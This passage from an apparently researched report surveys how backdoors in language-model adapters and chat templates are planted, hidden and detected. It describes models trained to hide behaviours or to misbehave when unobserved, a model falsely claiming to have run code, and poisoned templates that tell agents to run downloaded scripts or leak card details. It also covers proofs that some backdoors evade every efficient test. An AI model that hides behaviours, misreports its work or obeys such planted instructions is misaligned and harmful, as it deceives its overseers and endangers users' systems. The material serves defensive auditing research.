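Their tentative explanation uses a short program that answers "yes" if the hash of its input equals a certain value, and "no" otherwise. Anyone reading the program can see that it can answer "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible. A backdoored adapter might be similar, in that its hidden response is easy to elicit but the condition that triggers it is hard to find. This experiment had only 1,000 possible codes, so an auditor who knew their form could have tried them all, but a trigger chosen by a stranger could have any form.

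An auditor may therefore learn that an adapter has a hidden behaviour involving Harry Potter without being able to trigger it. That might be enough to reject the adapter, but it wouldn't convince a maker who denied the behaviour existed.

An earlier technique had the opposite limitation. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic recorded the internal activations (the numbers passed between layers) of models with planted backdoors as the models answered "yes" or "no" to general questions, such as whether they were doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for the two answers gave a linear test, or probe, that detected an active backdoor with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build the probe, but it could detect the backdoor only while the model was processing a triggered input. A company could use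 such a probe to monitor a running system, but it wouldn't help an auditor who never found the trigger.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. Goel and colleagues point out that no team had the original model for comparison. Someone auditing an adapter for a known base model has the original, but rarely has the training data.

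People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore use a software agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They added LoRA adapters to Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 test models covering 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it.

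The agent questions a model, uses whatever tool it has been given, and then makes ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which has another model write many different openings for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine or alter internal activations helped less, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, which often made the models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

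How Sheshadri and colleagues had trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. For the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a stranger's adapter doesn't know which combination it resembles, or whether it hides any behaviour at all. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure false alarms.

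### Larger interpreters and invented behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the narrowness of the first interpreters. They used the 70B Llama model and hundreds of training adapters with much more varied behaviours, including backdoors, rare quirks and harmful roles. After the usual training, they added a stage that teaches the interpreter to prefer accurate descriptions to wrong ones.

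With this interpreter, the agent succeeded in 59% of audits on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which would make the lead only about one point. The interpreter's answers included at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, even though those models had been trained not to admit their behaviour. On a replica of Marks and colleagues' model, the answers covered 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without the interpreter, but never mentioned the aim that connected the behaviours.

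Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate. A model's answers tend to describe the behaviours on which they trained the interpreter even when the model doesn't have them. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured how misleading this can be by attaching an interpreter of this type to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and collecting five answers to each of 100 general questions. A question counted as a hit if any of its five answers described the planted behaviour.

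The hit rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0% for one that switches to French entirely. For the second model, at least 99% of the answers described some other peculiar behaviour that it didn't have. Changing only the French-phrase adapter's training settings reduced its hit rate from nearly perfect to almost zero. The answers about a control model with no planted behaviour also included many invented quirks. An auditor with only the answers would have had a confident, specific description in every case and no good way to tell which to believe.

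Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new interpreter for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data. This raised the average hit rate from 39% to 66% and cut the share of answers describing invented behaviours from 59% to 29%. The method is little help with public adapters, which seldom come with their data. When the data is available, the interpreter can still reveal things that a search of the data would miss. One test model had been trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions, but the interpreter's answers often described a general tendency to say false things.

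Part of the trouble is that interpreters memorise their training data. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the loss of an interpreter trained by the original method fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, while its performance on AuditBench peaked early and then declined slightly. The interpreter also did worse on adapters trained with a different rank, learning rate or length of training, much as weight classifiers do. Boëlle and colleagues made the training set more varied by averaging the weights of pairs of adapters and combining their descriptions. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points without training more adapters.

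All these tests use adapters that researchers made for the purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead downloaded 213 adapters from the Hub and measured whether each made its base model more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. They trained interpreters to report whether an adapter made the model safer, left it unchanged or made it riskier for different categories of harm. They tested the interpreters on adapters from uploaders who were absent from the training set.

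| | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier using internal activations | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| Standard interpreter | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Yoshida and colleagues' improved interpreter | 72.6% | 60.6% |

The improved interpreter does only 7 to 8 points better than always giving the same answer, on a test set of only about 20 adapters. Its answers can include details that a simple classifier can't provide. But this task was easier than finding a backdoor, because the question named the category of harm and the interpreter had to choose between three answers.

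### Testing for a suspected behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start with a behaviour the auditor suspects and measure how readily the model learns to show it openly, rather than asking the model for a description. If the behaviour is already there behind a trigger, a small adjustment should be enough to make the model show it on any input, whereas a model without the behaviour has more to learn.

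The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, none of them containing the trigger, and fine-tunes the model on them. Only a random fraction p of the trainable numbers can change. Every few steps, another language model scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour. The auditor repeats the training with all the numbers free to change and computes

R = (final score with a fraction p) / (final score with all the numbers)

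The auditor then compares R with its value for a similar model believed not to have the behaviour, or for unrelated behaviours in the same model. If the fraction is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it's too large, both learn the behaviour easily.

Kane and colleagues first trained five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One failed to warn users of obvious dangers. Each model had a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ten prompting techniques did not distinguish the misbehaving models from the controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters revealed the difference, because each misbehaving model then scored higher than its control.

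They also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search of prompts had found neither of those last two behaviours in the model.

The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For an AuditBench model that is sceptical of laws regulating AI, Kane and colleagues used examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. Seven AuditBench models learned such related behaviours more readily than the original Qwen3 14B did. This evidence is limited because the researchers chose models that showed their behaviour clearly. The original model also had none of the same fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from fine-tuning in general.

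The method looks promising for a prompt-injection filter like Lelle's, because the auditor knows what to suspect and could train a clean filter as the control. Auditing an adapter that writes stories would require a separate set of examples for every bad behaviour the auditor could think of. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues haven't established its false positive or false negative rate. It could still complement an interpreter, whose answers would supply behaviours to test for, and neither step would require knowing the trigger.

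### Trusting a trained interpreter

Thompson warned that an attacker can corrupt the tools people use for inspection, and nobody can check an interpreter for this by reading its weights. Shenoy and colleagues have published their interpreters on the Hub. Anyone who downloads one to examine a stranger's adapter is relying on weights that are as unreadable as the adapter's. If the interpreter's maker had trained it to describe certain adapters as harmless, testing it on other adapters would not reveal this.

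PWB had only the suspect compiler to work with, but an auditor can train an interpreter on adapters made in-house, so the stranger who uploaded the suspect adapter has no control over the interpreter's training. The auditor can also make more adapters, some with known behaviours and some with none, to measure how often the interpreter is wrong.

The auditor can test an alarming description rather than take it on trust. If the interpreter describes an adapter as recommending a certain brand, the auditor can try to reproduce that behaviour. One clear example is good evidence, even if the interpreter is unreliable.

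Even an independently trained interpreter isn't separate from the adapter it examines, though. Their changes are added together in the same matrices, and Goel and colleagues warn that the interpreter could interfere with what it is supposed to describe. The adapter also affects the interpreter's answers, since it is part of the network that produces them. An attacker might train an adapter to hide its behaviour whenever an interpreter is attached, much as Thompson's code switched itself off under inspection. The AuditBench results are encouraging here, because the interpreter still described most of the behaviours that the models had been trained to hide. But that training used ordinary prompts designed to extract admissions and didn't prepare the models for an interpreter, whereas an attacker who downloads a public interpreter can practise against it.

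One way to check a description is to test whether it depends on the same weights as the behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares 32 pairs of adapters trained to make decisions and then report on how they made them. Both adapters in a pair had the same training data, settings and starting values, but they sat on different underlying checkpoints, and only one gave accurate reports. In the inaccurate models, the weights that mattered most for decisions were concentrated around layer 49, and those that mattered most for reports around layer 38. An auditor could treat a mismatch like this as a warning that a description is largely unrelated to what the model does, although these models were not trained to deceive an auditor.

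The auditor's interpreter also runs on the same base model as the suspect adapter, so a backdoor in the base could affect the interpreter's answers however carefully the auditor trained it. Goel and colleagues also used language models to write the training examples and grade the results. Such graders can be badly wrong. When six independent raters checked the grading in Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, they accepted only about 30% of the reports that the automatic grader had classed as correctly describing a broad behaviour. Auditors can measure this kind of error by having people check a sample of answers, and they can use a grader from another company.

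None of these precautions helps much when the interpreter describes an adapter as harmless, because the auditor then has no suspicious behaviour to reproduce. The auditor can measure how often the interpreter misses behaviours in adapters made in-house, but doesn't know what behaviour a stranger might have planted, or how.

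## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, no test that finishes in a reasonable time can detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plans to sell rejected applicants a small change to their application that will get it approved, and the bank wants to know whether the model allows this.

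### What "undetectable" means

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input very slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The necessary change can differ from one input to the next, unlike Lelle's trigger, which was a single phrase.

The backdoor is undetectable if the models it produces are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. Suppose a test receives a model and either flags it or passes it. Its advantage is

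advantage = | share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged |

A test's advantage is the difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models that it flags. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 2% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.88, while one that flags 60% of both has none. Computational indistinguishability means that every efficient test, including any not yet invented, has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n is a number the attacker can increase, such as the key length. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows.

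The definition has two versions. Black-box undetectability covers tests that only send inputs and read the outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes white-box undetectability as also covering tests with access to every weight and the training data, which makes it the stronger guarantee.

The proofs all assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve efficiently. They show that anyone with a working detector could use it to solve the problem. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, but cryptographers have tried to solve them for years without success.

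### A backdoor that requires a signature

The first theorem uses digital signatures. A signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes another key that anyone can use to check them. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many others. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is roughly the weakest assumption in cryptography.

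The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing model. Suppose the bank's form asks for the applicant's details, the amount wanted and a list of 512 recent transactions. The altered model converts each transaction to 1 if its number of cents is odd and 0 if it is even. If these 512 bits are a valid signature of the rest of the form, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

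| Application | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Income $60,000, loan $100,000 | Approve | Approve |
| Income $15,000, loan $100,000 | Reject | Reject |
| The same, with about half the transactions changed by one cent to form a signature | Reject | Approve |

The bank can send as many test forms as it likes, but the two models will give the same answers unless it forges a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant such a backdoor in any model, and that no efficient black-box test will detect it.

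The paper also describes a simpler version that checks for a fixed secret pattern. If the pattern has 128 bits, a random form matches it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A bank that tried a billion forms a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding a match. But anyone who read the weights could copy the pattern and use it. The signature version contains only the public key, so even someone with all the weights can't feasibly find a form on which the two models differ. Seeing some customers' altered forms doesn't help anyone create another either.

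Lelle's probe phrases worked because the filter also responded to phrases that resembled the trigger. A near match would not work with a signature, because one wrong bit normally makes it invalid. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses a related cryptographic tool, trapdoor functions, to study triggers that an attacker constructs after deployment rather than during training.

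Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can make the backdoor survive if the bank trains the network further. The attacker combines three copies of a network with a majority vote, so that changing any one weight never changes the output. Standard training adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change in it, so it would leave this network unchanged. An auditor would probably find that suspicious, because training changes an ordinary network.

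Anyone who can read the model can also spot the signature checker, since honest training wouldn't produce one. This theorem therefore applies only to auditors who can't examine the weights.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second theorem does cover auditors with full access, but only for particular training methods. The main one is called random Fourier features. It makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of

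w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

where x is the input, written as a list of numbers. Each g is a list of random numbers from the normal distribution (the bell curve), each b is a random number between 0 and 1, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training never changes the g and b values. It sets only the weights w.

A malicious company can follow this method exactly, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the g values. It draws them from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding a secret list of numbers to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore the decision. The change to the input is small because it affects only a few entries.

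Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish this model from one trained honestly, even given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. They assume that certain problems about lattices are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the distance between its closest points. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

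They prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights and the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. In this task, one must decide whether a cloud of random points is slightly more spread out in one unknown direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. The evidence for its hardness comes from another unproved conjecture, that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network.

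An auditor could have found Thompson's backdoor by reading the compiler's binary or comparing it with a clean one. With a random-features model, the auditor can read every number in the file that the machine runs and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. Comparing it with a clean model doesn't help, because two clean models built from different random numbers also have different weights.

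This attack still requires the company to choose the random numbers. It would fail if the bank supplied them and could verify that the company had used them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest having several servers generate the numbers jointly, so that only one server needs to be honest. They note that proving the training was correct would take far more computation than the training itself.

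The backdoor is also easier to copy than the signature version. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can compute the difference and use it on any other application. The backdoor may also give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the random Fourier features model even more strongly. The bank would therefore have a serious problem even with an honestly trained model of this type.

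### Obfuscated networks and newer proofs

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the maker obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The backdoor is also as hard to copy as the signature backdoor.

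An attacker can't make tiny numerical changes to words, so the proof for language models also assumes a steganographic function, which can hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

The backdoor stays hidden only if honest makers obfuscate their networks too. Otherwise, the obfuscation would give the attacker away. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies might do so to protect trade secrets and private training data. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for this, and the paper describes its constructions as "purely theoretical". An auditor can also reject any obfuscated model.

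Two papers study models closer to those in use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a pretrained image classifier that no efficient white-box test can detect, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends cryptographic methods to other modern image classifiers. It also describes an earlier construction for language models in which nobody can efficiently find the trigger, even with the weights, although an auditor might still notice that a backdoor exists.

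Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. They argue that this is fair because the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector has to accept it. This shows that no efficient detector can be right about every possible model, but one might still work on the models people actually upload, since honest makers don't normally add such noise. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8 percentage points in their experiments, which a careful buyer might notice.

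The theorem in Bogdanov and colleagues is stronger in one way, because it holds even against a test with unlimited computing power. The backdoor is of a different type. It lets its owner change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, for instance so that a face-recognition system treats two people as one. The theorem requires a network with three properties:

1. The first layer is a matrix of random numbers that training never changes, and it reduces n inputs to a smaller number m.
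2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The advantage of any test is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million numbers (n) to 100 (m), this bound is about 0.01.

Even unlimited computing power can't detect this kind of backdoor. An exhaustive search would find such a pair of inputs, but honest networks of this type also contain such pairs by chance, so finding one doesn't show that an attacker planted it. Nobody can efficiently find the pairs in an honest network. The attacker knows one because they start from a secret and build the random matrix around it. The resulting file is nearly indistinguishable from an honest one, and the main difference is that its maker knows a pair, which no inspection of the file could reveal.

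### How far the proofs apply to LoRA adapters

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, so no detector can catch them all. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because a detector might still catch most of the backdoors that attackers use.

The signature theorem applies to an adapter that runs on someone else's server. The operator could put a signature checker beside the model, and no set of test prompts would reveal it. The theorem doesn't rule out detection by someone who has downloaded the adapter and can read its weights. A LoRA file also can't add a separate checker, because it only changes matrices that the base model already has. None of these proofs shows that a working signature check would fit into those changes.

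The white-box theorems don't apply to adapters because each theorem compares backdoored models with a specific kind of honest model. With random features, the honest model's first layer follows the normal distribution by definition. Nobody has an exact description of the A and B matrices that ordinary training produces, so it isn't clear what a backdoored adapter would have to be indistinguishable from.

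An auditor who knows the base model can also look at the adapter's changes separately, but this may not expose a backdoor. Even if an auditor had the original classifier in Choudhary and colleagues' setting, subtracting it would leave either pure noise or noise with a hidden pattern, and telling these apart is the same hard problem. But a trained adapter doesn't normally look like pure noise, so the auditor could reject any adapter that does, whether or not it hides a pattern.

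Some LoRA variants come closer to meeting Bogdanov and colleagues' first condition, because they leave A, which compresses the input, at its random starting values and train only B. The theorem still doesn't apply, because the input also goes through the base model's matrix W₀, so two inputs with nearly the same Ax can produce very different outputs.

No published proof covers ordinary low-rank fine-tuning. The adapters in the earlier experiments got their backdoors from poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail to meet their white-box standard because existing methods can find its statistical traces. The success of weight classifiers on these adapters is therefore consistent with the theorems. But nobody has proved that a good enough classifier exists for every adapter.

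### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who doesn't have to judge the model in advance, but only has to decide, as each input arrives, whether it is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f and a source of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from that source becomes the trigger.
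3. The attacker builds a second model, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be drawn at random because, if the attacker could choose it, the two models could swap roles and the defender would have no basis for calling one of them the original. The random draw is also the least realistic part of the game, since real attackers choose their own triggers.

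A defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of error roughly proportional to V × ε, up to the 50% that comes from guessing. V is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of models as the largest number of inputs to which its models can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. If V is a million and ε is one in a trillion, the product is one in a million. A smaller ε means a rarer trigger, which is harder to find by testing but makes the defender's job easier in this game.

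The defence works by relearning the model. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model, learns a new model from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample will probably miss the few inputs whose answers the attacker changed. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer.

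Relearning can take more time than real defenders have. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of models that is efficiently learnable from examples. They also prove that none exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. That class is very general, so the result leaves open whether ordinarily trained networks are easier to defend.

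Decision trees show how a defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, ending at a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the attacker changed the answer for at most one input in a trillion, including the trigger. To single out so few inputs, the original and altered trees must together apply at least 40 tests to the trigger. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more tests deep in the original. The altered tree therefore almost certainly applies more than 20 tests to the trigger, and the defender can reject any input that takes more than 20.

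Nobody has a comparable proof for language models, but the input-by-input approach can work in practice. On one DeepSeek model, *LoRAScan* reduced attack success from 86–100% to below 5% for three kinds of backdoor, with no change on clean inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

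In the loan example, the bank could add a few random cents to each transaction before running the model. This would almost certainly spoil a signature, while an honest decision would hardly ever depend on a few cents. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turns this idea into a theorem for models that give a score between −1 and 1. The user adds random noise of size σ to the input many times and averages the model's scores. For any two inputs x and y, the averaged scores differ by at most

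(e√2 / σ) × (distance between x and y)

where e√2 is about 3.84. If σ is 40 and an attacker changes the input by a distance of 1, the averaged score changes by less than 0.1. This holds whatever the attacker did to the model.

The noise can increase the average error by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in the input and L is how quickly the correct score can change as the input changes. The bank can measure the actual increase on its own test data. A more serious problem is that the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that still works, and adding more noise might make the model useless.

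Averaging also fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers for all inputs close to a certain one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority whose fraud-detection model has a secret list of favoured people. The model could approve not only a favoured person's tax return but also every noisy version of it.

Their solution is to query the model on random inputs that may be far from the one in question. Suppose the correct score is a linear function of the input, so that it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To score a tax return, the defender picks two random returns on a line through it, say at distances 1 and 2 on the same side. If the model gives them scores of 5 and 7, the original return should score 3, even if the model gives that return a different score. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.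 The attacker can't corrupt the scores of many random returns without making the model visibly inaccurate.

This defence needs no access to the weights and no assumption about who made the model. The user can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but must assume that the correct answers follow a simple rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of the defence work when the correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Even for linear functions, with 100 input values, the basic version guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. A second version relaxes this requirement when the errors in the data are harmless noise.

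Language doesn't satisfy these conditions. Adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question, so the answer doesn't change smoothly with the text, and no known simple formula gives the right answers to all prompts. A company can still reword prompts or alter an adapter to try to disable a backdoor, but it has to find out by experiment whether that works.

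## A poisoned chat template and the unreadable soft prompt

The backdoors in these proofs are in a model's weights, but models are also distributed with text that anyone can read. The most common example is the chat template. A language model receives one stream of tokens, so the template adds markers to show where the instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies begin. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a template is also a small program. It can contain conditions and loops, it runs before every reply, and it can add text that the user never sees.

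People who run models on their own computers usually get the template inside a GGUF file, which packs it with the quantised weights. Publishers typically release only full-precision weights, so other people make most of the GGUF files. Any of them can change the template before uploading.

### Five malicious uploads in November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub on 26 November 2026. Five were malicious, and they came from two accounts.

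*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen model on 21 and 22 November. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", the models' chat template added a fake system instruction for AI agents that can run commands, telling them to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

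The other account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that 12 of them were empty and named after models expected soon. Mir2k uploaded models to the other two on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program after the weights, in a place that the loading software never reads. The templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November Mir2k replaced both with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. The hidden program would start only if a user ran the command, not when the model was loaded. It could steal passwords, record the keyboard and screen, and mine cryptocurrency.

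All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November, with 2,428 downloads between them. Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy, by which time the count had reached 2,807, according to Faisal. Düzgün counts downloads as victims in the article's title but acknowledges in the text that they are not the same. Many people who downloaded the files may never have run the command. Download counts can also be fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a malicious repository with over 200,000 downloads in a day, a figure HiddenLayer considered probably inflated.

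Most of the details come from Düzgün's project, Malspark, but others have checked some of them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German technology site, confirmed from Hugging Face's interface that all five repositories were disabled by 29 November. It also found a copy of one model still available from Ollama's library, with the same hash that Düzgün had given for the malicious file. 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, relays the findings and adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

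### How the scan found them

The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup. A template that makes a model print a command must contain the command or the means of producing it, so a program can search for suspicious wording.

Finding the hidden programs took only arithmetic. The header of a GGUF file lists the position and size of every block of weights, and so shows where the model ends. If the last block ends at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file is 5,012,000,000 bytes long, the model never uses the last 12 million bytes. A scanner can detect this from the header and the file size without downloading the rest. This makes a complete scan practical even though, by Faisal's account, the Hub's GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, which would take about 30 gigabytes a second to download in one day.

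Antivirus software did not flag the live files. Mir2k had compressed one of the programs, which removed the patterns that such software recognises. KIberblick also notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits each.

An auditor who read only Mir2k's templates on 24 November would have found nothing wrong, although the Windows programs were already in the files. Anyone who downloaded a file before 26 November has the program without the instruction that leads to it. This is another reason to record the hash of the audited version and to repeat the audit when the file changes.

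The count of five out of 3.27 million includes only repositories with a malicious template or hidden program that this scan could recognise. The scan did not test whether any model had a backdoor in its weights. Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). The two totals are not comparable, because each depends on what the scanner treats as suspicious.

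### Files that run code when someone loads them

A malicious template can only change the text the model reads, so a person or an agent still has to act on the result. Some other files are more dangerous because they run code as soon as someone loads them. Pickle, an older format for saving Python data, allows this by design. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two models on the Hub with malicious pickle code that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged.

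Adapters can carry the same danger. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) examined a repository whose files had names normally used for LoRA weights. When loaded in a controlled environment, the files made the computer read sensitive files and contact outside servers. An auditor who loaded the adapter on an ordinary computer to test its behaviour would have been attacked before the test began.

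The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. Düzgün notes that the format's loader also rejects files with unused space, so adding a program after the weights does not work.

The software that loads a repository can still have flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes several in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The library had a safeguard against running unreviewed code, but it checked the repository and loaded the code at different times. In one case the two steps were about 0.3 seconds apart, and an attacker could change the repository in between. Someone who inspected the repository before or after the change would have seen only harmless files. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026, before the security company Zafran published the details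 in July, and they now affect only people who use an older version.

### Comparing a template with the publisher's

An auditor can learn more from reading a chat template than from reading the source code of Thompson's compiler, because the software that runs the model interprets the template's text directly, with no separate binary that might do something else.

Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned chat templates, which add a hidden instruction to the prompt if the user's message contains a trigger and otherwise produce the normal prompt. Across 18 models, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, and without it accuracy hardly changed. The weights were unchanged, so a weight-level detector would have had nothing to find. In another test, a shopping agent sent card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three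 without it. *BadTemplate* (2026) also shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor through a template without any training.

Filters that check messages and documents for prompt injections don't help much, because the template adds its instruction separately. One defence reduced the attack's success rate against an agent from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any ordinary tasks. Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned files to the Hub, and the completed security scans raised no warnings. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

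The researchers recommend that users compare the template line by line with the original publisher's version. The backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that can have hundreds, so it is easy to miss when reading but obvious in a comparison. However, companies often customise templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules. In the researchers' tests, adding such rules to both the template and the system prompt made models refuse 12.5% more malicious requests on average. A hub that flagged every difference would therefore flag many legitimate uploads.

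A more selective scanner could look for templates that check the user's wording and then add an instruction. It would have caught the poisoned files in the study, although Fogel and colleagues admit that an attacker could disguise such logic. Disguise is less effective against a human reader, who can reject a template for being needlessly hard to follow. In April 2026, the Hub's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so one person spending five minutes on each could read them all in about 260 hours.

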